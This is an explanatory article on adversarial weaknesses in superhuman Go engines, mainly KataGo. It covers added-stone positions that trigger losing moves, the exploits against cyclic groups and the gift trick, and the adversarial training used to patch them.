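The Fox games were collected in addition to the original 99. The attacks succeeded least often in the games between AlphaGo Master and humans, which Master won 60–0. The team suspected that one-sided games are harder to attack because the winner is obvious. To test this, they had KataGo's 40-block network, with 800 visits, play new games against its weaker 20-block network. When the weaker network had 5 visits, the one-stone policy attack failed in all 20 games. Success rates rose as the weaker network was given more visits.

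That fits how the program works. In a one-sided game, few single moves change the winner, and the policy attack skips positions where the side to move is already losing. The success rates therefore depend partly on how close the games were.

### Results with search

The errors matter much more if an engine still makes them when it uses search. Because search makes each test far slower, the team ran tests with search only on KataGo, using 19 of AlphaGo Zero's games against itself, at the 0.5 level.

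| Visits | Value, one stone | Value, two stones | Policy, one stone | Policy, two stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 100% | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 89% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 89% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 84% | 89% | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 53% | 58% | 21% | 68% |

The paper's abstract reports that two added stones make KataGo with 50 visits play a losing move in 58% of these games. But in the table, 58% is the rate for the value attack, which concerns a wrong estimate, and the rate for losing moves is 68%. The abstract may understate the result for moves because the authors reported the lower figure as a minimum. The difference is only two games, since 58% is 11 out of 19 and 68% is 13. If the 19 games were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval around 11 successes would run from about a third to four fifths.

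A very small search made KataGo's moves worse. The one-stone policy attack succeeded in 84% of games against the network alone and in every game when KataGo searched 5 visits. This is plausibly because search also uses the value network to choose a move, and the added stones mislead that network more easily.

The rates dropped sharply between 25 and 50 visits, especially for the one-stone policy attack, which went from 15 games to 4. A low prior would produce this pattern. By the earlier rough calculation, a move whose estimated value is 0.3 below the favourite's needs a prior of about 4% to get its first visit within 50. At 1,600 visits, a prior of 0.75% is enough. So if the only fault is that the added stones have lowered the right move's prior to 1% or 2%, a longer search will usually fix it. The main results stop at 50 visits, where such corrections would only start to appear. Lan and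 colleagues illustrate one error at 100 visits but give no success rate for that setting.

The examiner has the same kind of network as the target engine, plus more visits and a hint, so the program can detect only mistakes that those advantages correct. If KataGo misjudges a position just as badly at 800 visits and with the right move already on the board, the examiner makes the same mistake and the program misses it. The results therefore provide little evidence about faults that persist however long KataGo searches.

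Lan and colleagues defend the limit by noting that extra visits require more computation and that engines such as MuZero, a later DeepMind program, were already superhuman with 50. But the MuZero result is evidence about a different engine. KataGo's sample configuration file, *gtp_example.cfg*, sets 500 visits per move, and serious users often allow many more. The experiment shows that KataGo makes these mistakes with a short search, but not how many remain at the settings people use.

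The amount of computation required also explains why the experiment stopped there. At 50 visits, the two-stone policy attack needed an average of 89,512 target searches and 41,702 examiner searches per game, which together took about 38 million network evaluations. The speed-up over brute force, calculated with the formula used for the networks alone, had fallen to about a factor of two. The 13 successful games came from about 1.7 million target searches, or one success per 130,000 searches.

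### Whether weaker players can see the mistakes

A program that tries this many positions and keeps those where the target engine and the examiner disagree will also collect the examiner's mistakes, so human checks are essential, particularly for positions where the target engine had searched.

The team drew 100 examples at random from all the experiments and showed them to three amateurs, ranked 2 kyu, 3 dan and 5 dan. For 90% of the examples, the amateurs quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless. They accepted the remaining 10% after longer thought and discussion. In one of those harder examples, the added stone captured an enemy stone, so it looked useful until they counted both sides' territory.

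In a second test, the amateurs saw the original board and move next to the altered board and move. They recognised every new move as one that turned a win into a loss when the target was a network without search, but only 70% when the target used search. Search removes the crudest errors, so the remaining ones tend to be subtler. For example, the amateurs could not confirm the error at 100 visits, where White fails to save a group, because they could not work out whether losing the group decides the game.

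The 100% figure is strong evidence that the networks make plain mistakes without search. The evidence for KataGo with search is weaker, because nearly a third of those mistakes are supported only by the examiner's judgement. The paper doesn't give the number of examples behind the 70%, and the amateurs could see the correct move, which makes a mistake easier to recognise.

The paper's abstract also mistakenly gives 90% as the share of examples that lead the engine to play an obviously inferior move. In the experiment, the 90% refers to the added stones, not the engine's moves.

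The test also included no beginners, so it doesn't show that the mistakes are obvious to them, although many probably are. Go ranks improve from about 30 kyu for a newcomer to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan upward, so all three amateurs were experienced club players. The conference version of the abstract says "amateur players" instead of "Go beginners".

Lan and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on NoGo, which uses Go's board and stones but forbids captures. The first player without a legal move loses. NoGo has no human experts, so they used an older kind of MCTS program, without a neural network, as the weaker player instead of humans. The target was the policy network of an AlphaZero-style engine that had won all 1,000 games against the MCTS program. The examiner was the same engine with 800 visits.

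An average game on a 9 by 9 board had about 10,000 possible altered positions, and the search ran 307 times faster than brute force. In 10 of 20 games, it found a position where the strong network chose a losing move and the weak program could confirm the mistake.

This result suggests that the errors don't come from something peculiar to Go or KataGo. Anyone can repeat the check with the weak program, although the result is still an engine's estimate. NoGo positions near the end of the game have few legal moves, so an exact solver could probably have proved some of the mistakes.

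### Dependence on the last move

Part of the explanation lies in the move history. AlphaGo Zero's network received the last eight board positions as input, and KataGo's network also takes recent moves into account. When the program adds its stones, they replace the real moves as the most recent in the record. In the first example, White's last real move was at E3. Lan and colleagues found that if KataGo's network is given E3 as the last move, it chooses E1 even without search, although the two meaningless stones are still on the board.

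According to David Wu, networks use recent moves because a search much stronger than the network alone chose them in self-play, so the network can learn to treat them as good and look for a reply that fits. A participant quotes this explanation in Hoffmann's forum thread *Trying to understand AlphaZero and LC0* (2025).

Wu illustrates this with a hallway that has a good lever at one end and a bad lever at the other. The network can't identify the good lever, but the search can. If the search has just stepped left, the good lever is probably on the left, so the network should keep going that way. The assumption that the previous move was good fails in branches that contain terrible moves, but accuracy matters less there because a sensible player will avoid those branches.

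A meaningless stone breaks the assumption in the position on the board, where accuracy matters most. The network may evaluate the pointless move as if it had a purpose, or it may just lose a useful clue about where the fighting is. The E1 example fits the second explanation better, since the mistaken move at E11 is not close to either added stone.

The team tried a remedy based on this. It rearranged the end of the game record so that different moves came last, ran the policy network on both versions, and averaged the probabilities:

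p_robust(a) = ½ p(a | original order) + ½ p(a | rearranged order).

On the same 19 games, with η_adv at 0.5 and no search, the success rate of the one-stone policy attack fell from 84% to 58%, and the two-stone rate fell from 100% to 89%. With only one extra network evaluation, both rates were lower than at 25 visits (79% and 100%).

Even with the remedy, the two-stone attack succeeded in 17 of 19 games. The average gives the misleading order half the weight, so this result doesn't show that the order of moves explains only a small part of the problem. If the network gives a losing move 90% in one version and the right move 70% in the other, the losing move still comes out ahead. Lan and colleagues don't report a test with the rearranged order alone, which would have separated the effect of the stones from the effect of the history.

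### Reaching such a position in a game

An opponent would have trouble using these positions to win. The target engine is to move in s, so it takes the first of the two extra turns and would have to pass or waste a stone before the opponent could take the second. In a real game the engine would play its good move from s instead, and the altered position would never arise.

The players could make the pointless exchange earlier in the game, so that the real moves come last in the record. In the E1 example, this alone is enough for the network to find the right move. Some errors may well remain when the moves are reordered, but the experiments do not show how many.

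Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no way to steer an engine into the positions they found. They suggest training an opponent to do this, and dispute that the adversary in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* did it under realistic scoring.

### What has changed in KataGo since

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on newer networks. Several changes to KataGo could affect the result, but only a new test would show by how much.

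The most relevant change is a setting in KataGo's configuration file that stops "bad or bogus move sequences" before the current position from influencing the engine's choice of move. It is on by default when KataGo analyses a position and off when it plays. The comments in *gtp_example.cfg* suggest turning it on when KataGo has to play from positions that it did not choose the moves to reach, as in the altered games. According to KataGo's guide to its analysis engine, users who have a position without its history should leave the list of moves empty rather than invent an order. A later fix, recorded in KataGo's *Releases*, stopped the network from receiving the ladder status of stones in earlier positions when a user had hidden the history.

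KataGo version 1.13.0 also added an "optimistic policy", an extra output intended to help the search find unexpectedly good moves (release notes, *Better models and search and training, many improvements*). If this raises the prior of a move like E1, the search will try that move sooner.

KataGo's *Releases* (2026) describes an experimental analysis feature. When a user steps forward through a variation and the engine finds a good move it had missed, it can reuse that finding after the user steps back. The feature is off by default and depends on someone exploring the right variation first.

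Lan and colleagues also proposed adding the positions they found to an engine's training data but did not try it. The simplest useful experiment would be to run the same positions through a current KataGo network at 500 visits or more, once with the move history and once without. Any error that remained in both runs would have to come from the stones on the board.

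## Cyclic groups in Go and the hand-built board that led to them

Michael Dennis, a researcher at Berkeley, built a Go position by hand that no real game would produce. Black, to move, can win by following a rule simple enough for a beginner. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, this board inspired the search for ways to beat KataGo, which uncovered the engine's trouble with cyclic groups.

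Black's stones stand in several separate columns. Two neighbouring columns can connect through either of two empty points, so White has to occupy both points to keep them apart. Black therefore plays as follows:

- If White takes one of the two points between a pair of columns, Black takes the other.
- If White plays anywhere else, Black connects any two columns that are still separate.

White never gets both points, so all the columns eventually connect. They then surround a large white group on the right, which Black captures to win the game. Anyone can check this argument without an engine.

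KataGo played the position against itself and lost 40% of the games as Black. The researchers suspect that the win is hard for KataGo because it takes many correct replies in a row, and a single miss lets White cut the columns apart. For example, if Black had to answer ten threats and missed each with a probability of 5%, it would fail in about 40% of games (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The researchers did not test this explanation. They also did not report the number of visits, so the result doesn't show how KataGo would do with a long search.

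The board is also not near-natural, and nothing like it might ever arise in a game against KataGo. The team therefore trained an adversary that had to reach its winning positions through ordinary play from an empty board. The first version won through a trick with passing. The team blocked that trick and trained again, and the new adversary won by capturing large groups whose stones formed a loop.

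### Capturing a cyclic group

The diagram shows a small, invented example of a cyclic group, in which a black chain forms a loop around white stones. The groups in the adversary's games were much larger. X is a black stone, O is a white stone, and the other letters mark empty points. White's outer stones have plenty of liberties beyond the edge of the diagram.

```
. O O O O O .
O O a b c O O
O X X X X X O
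O X O O O X O
O X O e O X O
O X O O d X O
O X X X X X O
O O O O O O O
```

Black's loop has sixteen stones and four liberties: a, b and c outside, and d inside. The seven white stones inside have two liberties, d and their single eye at e. They look dead, because one eye is normally not enough. But Black needs two moves to capture them, first d and then e, and the loop has no eye of its own. Suppose it is White's turn and Black keeps playing elsewhere:

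1. White plays a, which leaves the loop with three liberties. Black can still save it by playing d. If White then plays b, Black plays e, captures the seven stones and has plenty of room for two eyes.
2. White plays b, which leaves two liberties, and now Black is too late. If Black plays d, White captures the loop at c. If Black plays c, White captures it at d.
3. White plays c, which leaves only d.
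4. White plays d and captures all sixteen stones.

White has to leave d until last. If White played there first, the inner stones' only liberty would be e, and Black could capture them at once.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, annotated a full-size example on *Game analysis*, a page of the project's website. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits and by move 9 estimated its chance of winning at above 90%. At move 20 the adversary began to build a small square of four white stones that would normally count as dead. KataGo surrounded them with a loop of stones, which the adversary slowly surrounded from move 74. Until White's move 189, Black could have saved the loop with straightforward moves, and a person who had played for a few months might have found some of them. KataGo played elsewhere and lost by 83.5 points.

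### KataGo's estimates while the loop is dying

In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its winning chances at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then dropped sharply, often one move before the adversary captured the loop. In the miniature, the drop would come after White's third move, when Black's position has already been lost for a full turn.

Sometimes the estimate swung back and forth before the capture. In one game with 4,096 visits per move, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 91% at move 248 and less than 1% at move 250. The estimate was back above 99% at move 254, below 1% at move 266, at 99% at move 268, and below 1% again at move 272. The adversary captured the group on the next move. The players were fighting a ko, and a ko can change which group will die from one move to the next. But the adversary's estimates changed much more slowly, so KataGo's misjudgement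 probably caused most of the swings.

This is mainly a fault in the value network. If KataGo wrongly rates the loop as safe, saving it seems to gain nothing, so a move elsewhere that gains a few points looks at least as good.

The adversary exploited this to win 97.3% of 1,000 games against the strongest well-tested KataGo network of 2022, which had 40 blocks and used 4,096 visits per move. When the same network used ten million visits, the adversary won 72% of 50 games, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 84%. Even 58% is far more than would be expected from such a weak player. In more than 2,300 games against the public on the KGS Go server, the adversary ranked around 17 kyu, the level of a novice.

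The wins were rarely close. *Cyclic attack*, another page of the project's website, shows six wins by 89.5 to 167.5 points against KataGo with ten million visits.

### How much search the right move takes

An engine with more search may win more often by avoiding loops, without judging them any better. To separate these two abilities, Pelrine picked ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. He chose positions where the right move and the wrong moves were fairly clear. The team then gave KataGo more visits. In a second test, the team used six positions in which the decisive mistake came only three moves before the capture.

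| Visits | Right move, first ten positions | Right move, six positions close to capture |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

More search helped, but KataGo needed a lot of it. In the last of the six positions, it still chose the wrong move after a million visits and found the right one after 2.5 million.

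These ten positions came from games by an earlier version of the adversary, which had trained only against KataGo with up to 256 visits. The final version trained against up to 131,072 visits and learned to set deeper traps. In 25 of its wins against KataGo with ten million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it, compared with 6.4 moves in 25 wins against KataGo with less search. A difference this large would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time.

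The researchers then took five positions from random games that the adversary had won against KataGo playing with a million visits. Each position was again KataGo's last chance to win. Given a billion visits, KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

According to the researchers, ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so a billion would take more than four days. By the earlier rough calculation, a billion-visit search tries a move even if its prior is only one in 100,000 and its value looks 0.3 worse than the favourite's. A low prior for the saving move is therefore unlikely to explain the failures on its own. It is more likely that the value network also misjudges many positions the search reaches, or that several of the attacker's moves have low priors.

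The five positions show that such errors exist but not how common they are, because a human expert chose them from games that KataGo lost. The expert had no exact solution to rely on, but the judgement has good support because the adversary did capture the group in these games. No comparable evidence confirms that the proposed saving moves would have won, although the researchers describe the correct and incorrect moves in their test positions as relatively decisive.

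### Breaking the loop with one stone

The team then used such positions to study the network without search. They made pairs of nearly identical boards, one with a closed loop and one without.

The two positions in one pair, taken from a game between a human and KataGo, differ only in the colour of a single stone. Changing that stone broke the loop and altered the score by at most one point, but it did not change the winner, the best moves, any group's liberty count, or which groups would live. KataGo's evaluation still changed dramatically, so at least one of the two evaluations must have been badly wrong. With the loop intact, KataGo failed to recognise that its group was dead.

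The researchers made another pair from a simple hand-built position by swapping the colours of two neighbouring stones. They made a third from one of the adversary's games, in which the loop really was alive, by moving one stone one point. As a control, they made a similar change to a board whose loop was already broken.

The researchers compared the network's internal values, or activations, on the two boards of each pair. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number per point on the board. Up to layer 25, the activations looked fairly similar. At layer 26, two or three channels differed across the whole board. The same channels stood out in all three pairs, though more faintly when the loop was alive, and they showed nothing unusual in the control.

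A channel that changes across the whole board may only reflect a new estimate of who is winning. The pair with the living loop is some evidence against this, because the channels still differed even though the winner was clear on both boards. But the difference was fainter in this pair, so the channels may respond both to the loop and to its effect on the evaluation.

The researchers caution that the layer 26 channels may not be where the mistake starts. When they compared the original network with a version trained on cyclic positions, the two began to differ noticeably several layers earlier, particularly around layers 21 and 22. They report no attempt to edit the channels, as the ladder study of Leela Zero did, and see whether KataGo then judged the loop correctly, so the evidence about these channels is only a correlation.

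### The double-counting conjecture

David Wu proposed an explanation in the comments on *Go has been un-solved*. Information in a convolutional network moves only from neighbour to neighbour, so the network could count a group's liberties by passing running totals along its stones. If a stone receives a total of 3 from the east and has one more liberty to the north, it passes 4 to the west.

This works if the group has branches but no loops, because every branch ends and each total includes a liberty only once. In a loop, the totals can keep going round and add the same liberties again. In the miniature above, one lap gives the correct count of four, and a second lap gives eight. In a network with 40 ordinary blocks, information can travel at most about 80 board points, which is enough for five laps of a sixteen-stone loop or two laps of a forty-stone loop.

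Wu does not expect small loops to cause trouble, because a few layers are enough to recognise the ring of stones around a one-point eye, and such rings appear constantly in training. Wu estimates that large loops that are not already safe for another reason occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so the network would gain very little in training from learning a more complicated method that handles them.

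In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu extends the idea to eyes. Extra eyes could do more damage than extra liberties, because two eyes make a group safe whatever surrounds it. They might also explain why the liberty counts in KataGo's input don't prevent the mistake, since a group with exactly two liberties is safe if both are eyes.

Real loops also make eyes harder to judge. *False eyes and snakes*, a web page about Go shapes, explains that an eye usually counts as false when enemy stones separate the chains around it. But if those chains connect by a detour, the eye is real. A large loop can provide that detour, so some looped groups live with eyes that look false. Wu points out that the faulty method therefore often gives the right answer by luck, which further reduces the pressure on the network to learn a better one.

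The best evidence for the conjecture comes from editing positions. Wu found across many boards that the misjudgement disappeared when the surrounding stones no longer linked back to themselves, even if they still enclosed the inner group. It made no difference whether most of the loop's liberties were outside or shared with the inner group. *Go has been un-solved* had doubted the conjecture because KataGo solves simpler problems with liberties inside a group. Wu's edited positions answer that objection well because they keep the inner group and remove only the loop.

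These tests show that a closed loop triggers the error, but they don't show that the network counts anything twice. A network that had learned to treat large enclosing shapes as safe could behave the same way. Wu was more than 70% confident that the account was broadly right, but acknowledged that some details might be wrong.

Some of the adversary's games suggest that the loop need not be completely closed. KataGo misjudged groups with one stone missing from the loop, perhaps because the network treated the stones on either side of the gap as practically connected. Before the adversary learned to target loops, it beat KataGo without search by capturing large groups with few liberties, most of which were not cyclic. That method won almost no games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. So the network alone also misjudges other large groups, but search corrects those errors much more easily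 than it corrects errors about cyclic groups.

A more direct test would keep the shape of the loop fixed while changing its number of liberties or eyes. A rise in the network's internal estimate of two or three times the true change would be strong evidence of double counting. In the comments on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, the researchers said they planned to study the network's internals further, but nobody seems to have published a test that settles the question.

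### Whether convolution is to blame

Wu's explanation is that convolution makes the faulty method easy to learn and that large loops are too rare in training to correct it. Experiments with transformers help to separate these two causes, because a transformer can compare any two points on the board directly, without passing information from neighbour to neighbour.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained a Go engine with a transformer instead of a convolutional network, but it still lost to cyclic attacks. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI, the original adversary beat this engine at low visit counts, and an adversary with further training beat it even when the engine searched enough to be superhuman. Convolution therefore can't be the whole cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suggest that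 self-play may cause it, since both copies of an engine can share a mistake.

Architecture still seems to matter. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared a 10-block convolutional network with one that mixed in three transformer blocks. On positions with large loops, the mixed network cut the mean squared error from 2.58 to 1.07. In a small sample of 24 of the adversary's games, it also cut what the paper calls the attack probability from 70.44% to 23.91%.

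Both of these networks learned from a million games between strong human players, not from self-play. The convolutional one was still highly vulnerable, so self-play isn't necessary for the weakness either. Large loops hardly ever appear in human games or self-play games, so the most plausible shared cause is the shortage of examples.

### Other engines and human players

Before the adversary existed, Wu had entered test positions by hand into Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo (another independent copy of AlphaZero's method) and found that all three badly misjudged cyclic groups. Wu checked particular positions rather than running a systematic experiment, so there is no error rate, but the checks do show that the fault isn't limited to one network or to KataGo's code.

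The adversary itself did much worse against engines it had not trained on. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo with 80,000. This is partly because it chose its moves by predicting KataGo's replies, and the other engines often replied differently. The low win rates are therefore weak evidence of how well these engines judge loops. Even a few wins by a player of novice strength would be very hard to explain unless these engines shared a weakness with KataGo.

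Human players can adapt the method more easily. Pelrine used it without a computer's help during the games:

1. Place a small group where the engine will surround it.
2. Surround the engine's stones in turn, while securing enough territory elsewhere that the capture will decide the game.
3. Remove the loop's last ways of escaping before the engine's evaluation changes.

In one game against KataGo with 100,000 visits, Pelrine had the inner group in place by move 36 and had surrounded the loop by move 122. KataGo resigned at move 210. It was using a newer network than the one the adversary had trained against, and the newer network was at least about as strong.

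*Human games*, the project's collection of these results, also includes a win against Leela Zero with 100,000 visits and six wins in nine games against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits. On KGS, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest bot on the server. In the remaining game, Pelrine captured the loop, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. Other players have since used the method against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and Tencent's FineArt.

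Pelrine also beat JBXKata005 after giving it handicaps of three, five and nine stones. A professional given a nine-stone handicap would almost certainly beat any opponent.

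## Training KataGo on positions with cyclic groups

KataGo's self-play games almost never contained a large cyclic group, so in December 2022 David Wu began running a small share of them from positions that already had one. Nobody had a short routine for judging cyclic groups like the one Wu had for ladders, so the network had to learn from examples.

### How a chosen position enters self-play

A self-play game normally starts from an empty board, but in a seeded game, both copies of KataGo play on from a stored position. Wu had already used this method for other weaknesses, mostly with positions from professional games in which the human had found a better move than KataGo. According to Jane Street's post on KataGo's training, the position serves only as the starting board, and the network doesn't receive the best move or an evaluation.

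The network can still learn from such a game because the game has a result. Suppose Black has a loop that needs saving, and the value network rates it as safe. The learning probably goes like this:

1. Black plays elsewhere. White fills the loop's liberties, perhaps for unrelated reasons, until the capture is close enough for the search to find it.
2. White wins. Training then lowers the value network's estimate of Black's chances in the positions from that game.
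3. In later games, the search sees that ignoring the loop is bad and chooses the saving move. The policy network learns to give that move a higher prior.

At first, about 0.08% of the training games started from cyclic positions. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Wu added other kinds of cyclic position that online Go players had found. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu called the training a very early experiment and said that the adversary had made it much easier to generate examples.

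Wu also made contrasting versions of positions by hand, with different numbers of liberties and eyes. Many large loops are safe, and if every seeded loop were doomed, the network could learn that large loops die. A participant in the thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* wrote that a network that hasn't learned a concept will mistake some dead groups for living ones and some living groups for dead ones.

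A bug in komi may have affected the early seeded games. *Various bugfixes for search and training*, KataGo's notes for a February 2023 release, lists a fix for a bug that reversed komi in training games started from an existing position with White to move. Reversing the usual komi shifts the score by 15 points. This probably did little harm here, because capturing a large loop is usually worth far more.

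### The first five months

After two months, Wu reported in the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* (previously titled *Go has been un-solved*) that the network's predictions had changed dramatically for many cyclic positions. The predictions were still improving from one network to the next, though more slowly for some kinds of position than others. Wu took the quick change as evidence that ordinary self-play had contained far fewer cyclic positions than the seeded games.

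The adversary's win rate also fell sharply. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that it won all 1,048 games against the 2022 network, which played without search and with the passing trick blocked. It won only 118 of 2,000 games (5.9%) against a network from May 2023, also without search, according to *Early adversarial training*, a page of the project's website.

Some of this improvement may not come from the seeded games. The 2022 network had 40 blocks, whereas the May 2023 network had 60 and more training of every kind. A fairer comparison would use the last 60-block network from before the seeding began. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* lists that network as a reference point but doesn't test it. Still, the seeding probably caused most of the improvement, because the shift Wu saw came within two months and on the kind of position that had been added.

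The researchers then trained the adversary further against the May 2023 network. It won 188 of 400 games (47%) when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 (17.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 33%) when KataGo used 100,000. The attack had become harder, since the original adversary had won 72% of its games against the 2022 network even with ten million visits. The adversary still won by capturing loops, but it had moved them from the corner of the board to the middle of one side.

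Before these results, participants in the *Potential rank inflation* thread had discussed whether this kind of repair could ever be finished. In image recognition, a network that trains on altered photographs often learns to resist those alterations but remains just as vulnerable to slightly different ones. One participant was more hopeful about Go because each attack so far had exploited a fault that a person could describe, such as passing too early or misjudging loops. KataGo might therefore learn the missing concepts one at a time until no obvious ones were left, and search could correct the remaining errors once the network had roughly the right idea.

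### New attacks on the seeded networks

Tseng and colleagues tested this hope on two later networks, from December 2023 and May 2024. Both had received at least twice as much seeded training as the May 2023 network.

Tseng and colleagues mainly judged KataGo by whether it still made mistakes that a person would avoid. The engine fails this standard if an observer who knows everything could pick moments in a game at which a human of ordinary skill, taking over without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately get a much better result. They also asked how much computation it takes to train a successful adversary, and whether the engine can overcome its weakness efficiently by searching longer.

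The adversaries had small networks of 6 blocks and used 600 visits per move. Like the original adversary, they could query KataGo's network but couldn't read its weights. The table gives their results, along with those for May 2023. The last column compares the total computation used to train each adversary, including the earlier adversary it was developed from, with the computation used to train the KataGo network.

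| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Adversary's wins | Adversary's training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The December 2023 network never lost to the original adversary, so the seeded games had worked against the attack they were based on. The new cyclic adversary gave the group inside the loop a different shape, with two places where black and white stones cut across each other. *Positional adversarial training*, the project's page on these games, describes one that KataGo lost with 65,536 visits. KataGo had loosely surrounded the inner group by move 98. It had its last chance to save the loop at move 210, and the adversary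 captured the loop at move 217.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from this attack and from the gift attack to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which beat the May 2024 network by building larger, oblong loops. In one game KataGo closed the loop itself at move 198. That move lost the game, although the capture came only at move 233.

Training for this adversary started from the May 2023 adversary and took about 290 more GPU-days (days of work for one V100 graphics processor), compared with about 41,500 for the May 2024 network.

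The 27% and 56% figures at 65,536 visits come from different adversaries. The second may have found a better attack, so the rise doesn't mean that KataGo had got worse at judging loops.

Pelrine also learned both cyclic attacks and used them against the December 2023 network. The double-cut attack failed more than 20 times because KataGo kept responding to the danger in time. Pelrine finally won with it at 512 visits by threatening, near the end, to cut off the tail of the loop while also filling one of the loop's liberties. KataGo let the tail go, which was reasonable, since connecting it would have killed the whole group. It then had one more chance to save the rest by capturing part of the inner group, which would have left it well ahead, but it played elsewhere. The large-loop attack was easier, and Pelrine won with it on the third attempt, against 4,096 visits.

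Wu attributes the repeated failures to the enormous variety of cyclic fights. The loop may have a big eye, a small eye or none. The group inside may be alive, dead or unsettled, and the loop may also be racing against stones outside it. There may be a ko, or another loop inside the first. Ordinary capturing races are just as varied, but self-play produces plenty of them. What the network learns from those races doesn't seem to carry over well enough to loops, and a few tenths of a percent of the games can cover only some of the cases. The differences hardly matter to a human, because the same method of counting works for all of them.

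### The gift attack

In the gift attack, the adversary learned to get KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, which brings a dead group back to life. The attack doesn't involve loops. To find something new, Tseng and colleagues started this adversary from an early version of the original one that hadn't yet learned to capture cyclic groups.

The diagram shows an invented example in the top left corner of the board. O is White, played by KataGo, and X is Black.

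```
. . X a O b O .
X X X X X O O .
O O O O O O . .
```

Black's group is dead. The two empty points in the corner make only one eye, and Black can't make another on the right. If Black plays a, White connects at b. Black can't play b at all, because the stone would have no liberty. White can therefore leave the position alone. Instead, KataGo plays as follows:

1. White plays a. White now has two stones side by side, and their only liberty is b.
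2. Black plays b and captures both.
3. White would like to play on the point between a and b, which would capture the black stone at b and leave Black with one eye again. But this would restore exactly the position in the diagram, so superko forbids it.
4. White has to play elsewhere. Black fills the point between a and b, which makes a second eye at a, and the group lives.

White had no reason to start this, even if the recapture were legal. The exchange would only restore the position in the diagram with Black to move, so White would gain no more than by passing.

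Whether the trick works depends on which repetition rule is used. The ordinary ko rule allows the recapture, because the board just before Black's capture had two white stones there, not one. Positional superko, which compares only the stones on the board, forbids it. Situational superko also compares whose turn it is, so it would allow the recapture, since White was to move in the diagram and Black would be to move after the recapture. White can also get round the ban by first making a threat elsewhere that Black has to answer, which changes the board so that the recapture no longer repeats an earlier position. An attacker therefore has to leave KataGo few such threats.

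In a game on the project's page, KataGo estimated its winning chances at 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones at move 206, when this was still harmless, and repeated the offer several times. At move 263 the adversary made an eye at the top, after which another gift there would save the adversary's whole group. KataGo gave the stones away at move 344, the adversary captured them at move 345, and the group had two eyes at move 347. KataGo was probably still ahead, but it made the same mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

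KataGo's network receives an input that marks the moves superko forbids, but when KataGo considers the gift, superko doesn't yet forbid any relevant move. The recapture becomes illegal only after Black has taken the two stones, so the network has to predict this two moves ahead.

Wu found that the network's raw outputs in these positions didn't change when the superko rule did. Wu's best guess is that the network has learned to ignore the rule because the choice of superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. Similar shapes also turn up fairly often in real games, where they are usually harmless because the stones were played in a different order. If White had played a first and the stone next to it second, for example, the board in the diagram would never have occurred, and White could recapture. The stones on the board would be the same in both cases, with only the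 history differing.

This explanation fits the evidence well, though nobody seems to have tested it by training a network on games where the rule matters more often. It also explains why search helps more here than with loops. The policy and value networks are both wrong, but the mistake takes only two or three moves to play out. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but was much less effective at high visit counts. Tseng and colleagues estimate that this network needs only about 64 visits to be superhuman.

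Pelrine beat KataGo this way when it had a single visit, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. Pelrine could easily build the right shapes, but KataGo didn't give up the stones. The researchers suspect that KataGo gives them up only when no other move looks much more valuable and it spends too few visits on that part of the board to detect the problem. An adversary that can query the network can arrange these conditions more easily than a person can.

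Wu added gift positions to the training in February 2024, but the main results for the May 2024 network don't include the gift adversary, so it isn't clear how well this worked. The gift fault should be easier to fix than the one with cyclic groups, because it involves one short sequence instead of many kinds of fights.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also trained KataGo on many more adversarial games. Starting from the 2022 network, they trained KataGo against the current adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. In each defence round, 18% of the games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play. With 256 visits, KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary it trained against in more than 95% of games, but it rarely reached 100%. The ninth adversary still won 59% of games against the final network at 4,096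 visits and 42% at 65,536. Two further adversaries from outside the nine rounds won 81% and 91% at 512 visits with new cyclic attacks. At 4,096 visits these fell to 4% and 5%, so the final network had some general protection when it searched longer. One of the two also relied on passing in the opening, and *Iterated adversarial training* notes that changing one of KataGo's settings for passes is enough to defeat it. The final network was weaker than the 2022 network it had started from, losing 66% of their games with 4,096 visits on each side.

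### A transformer engine

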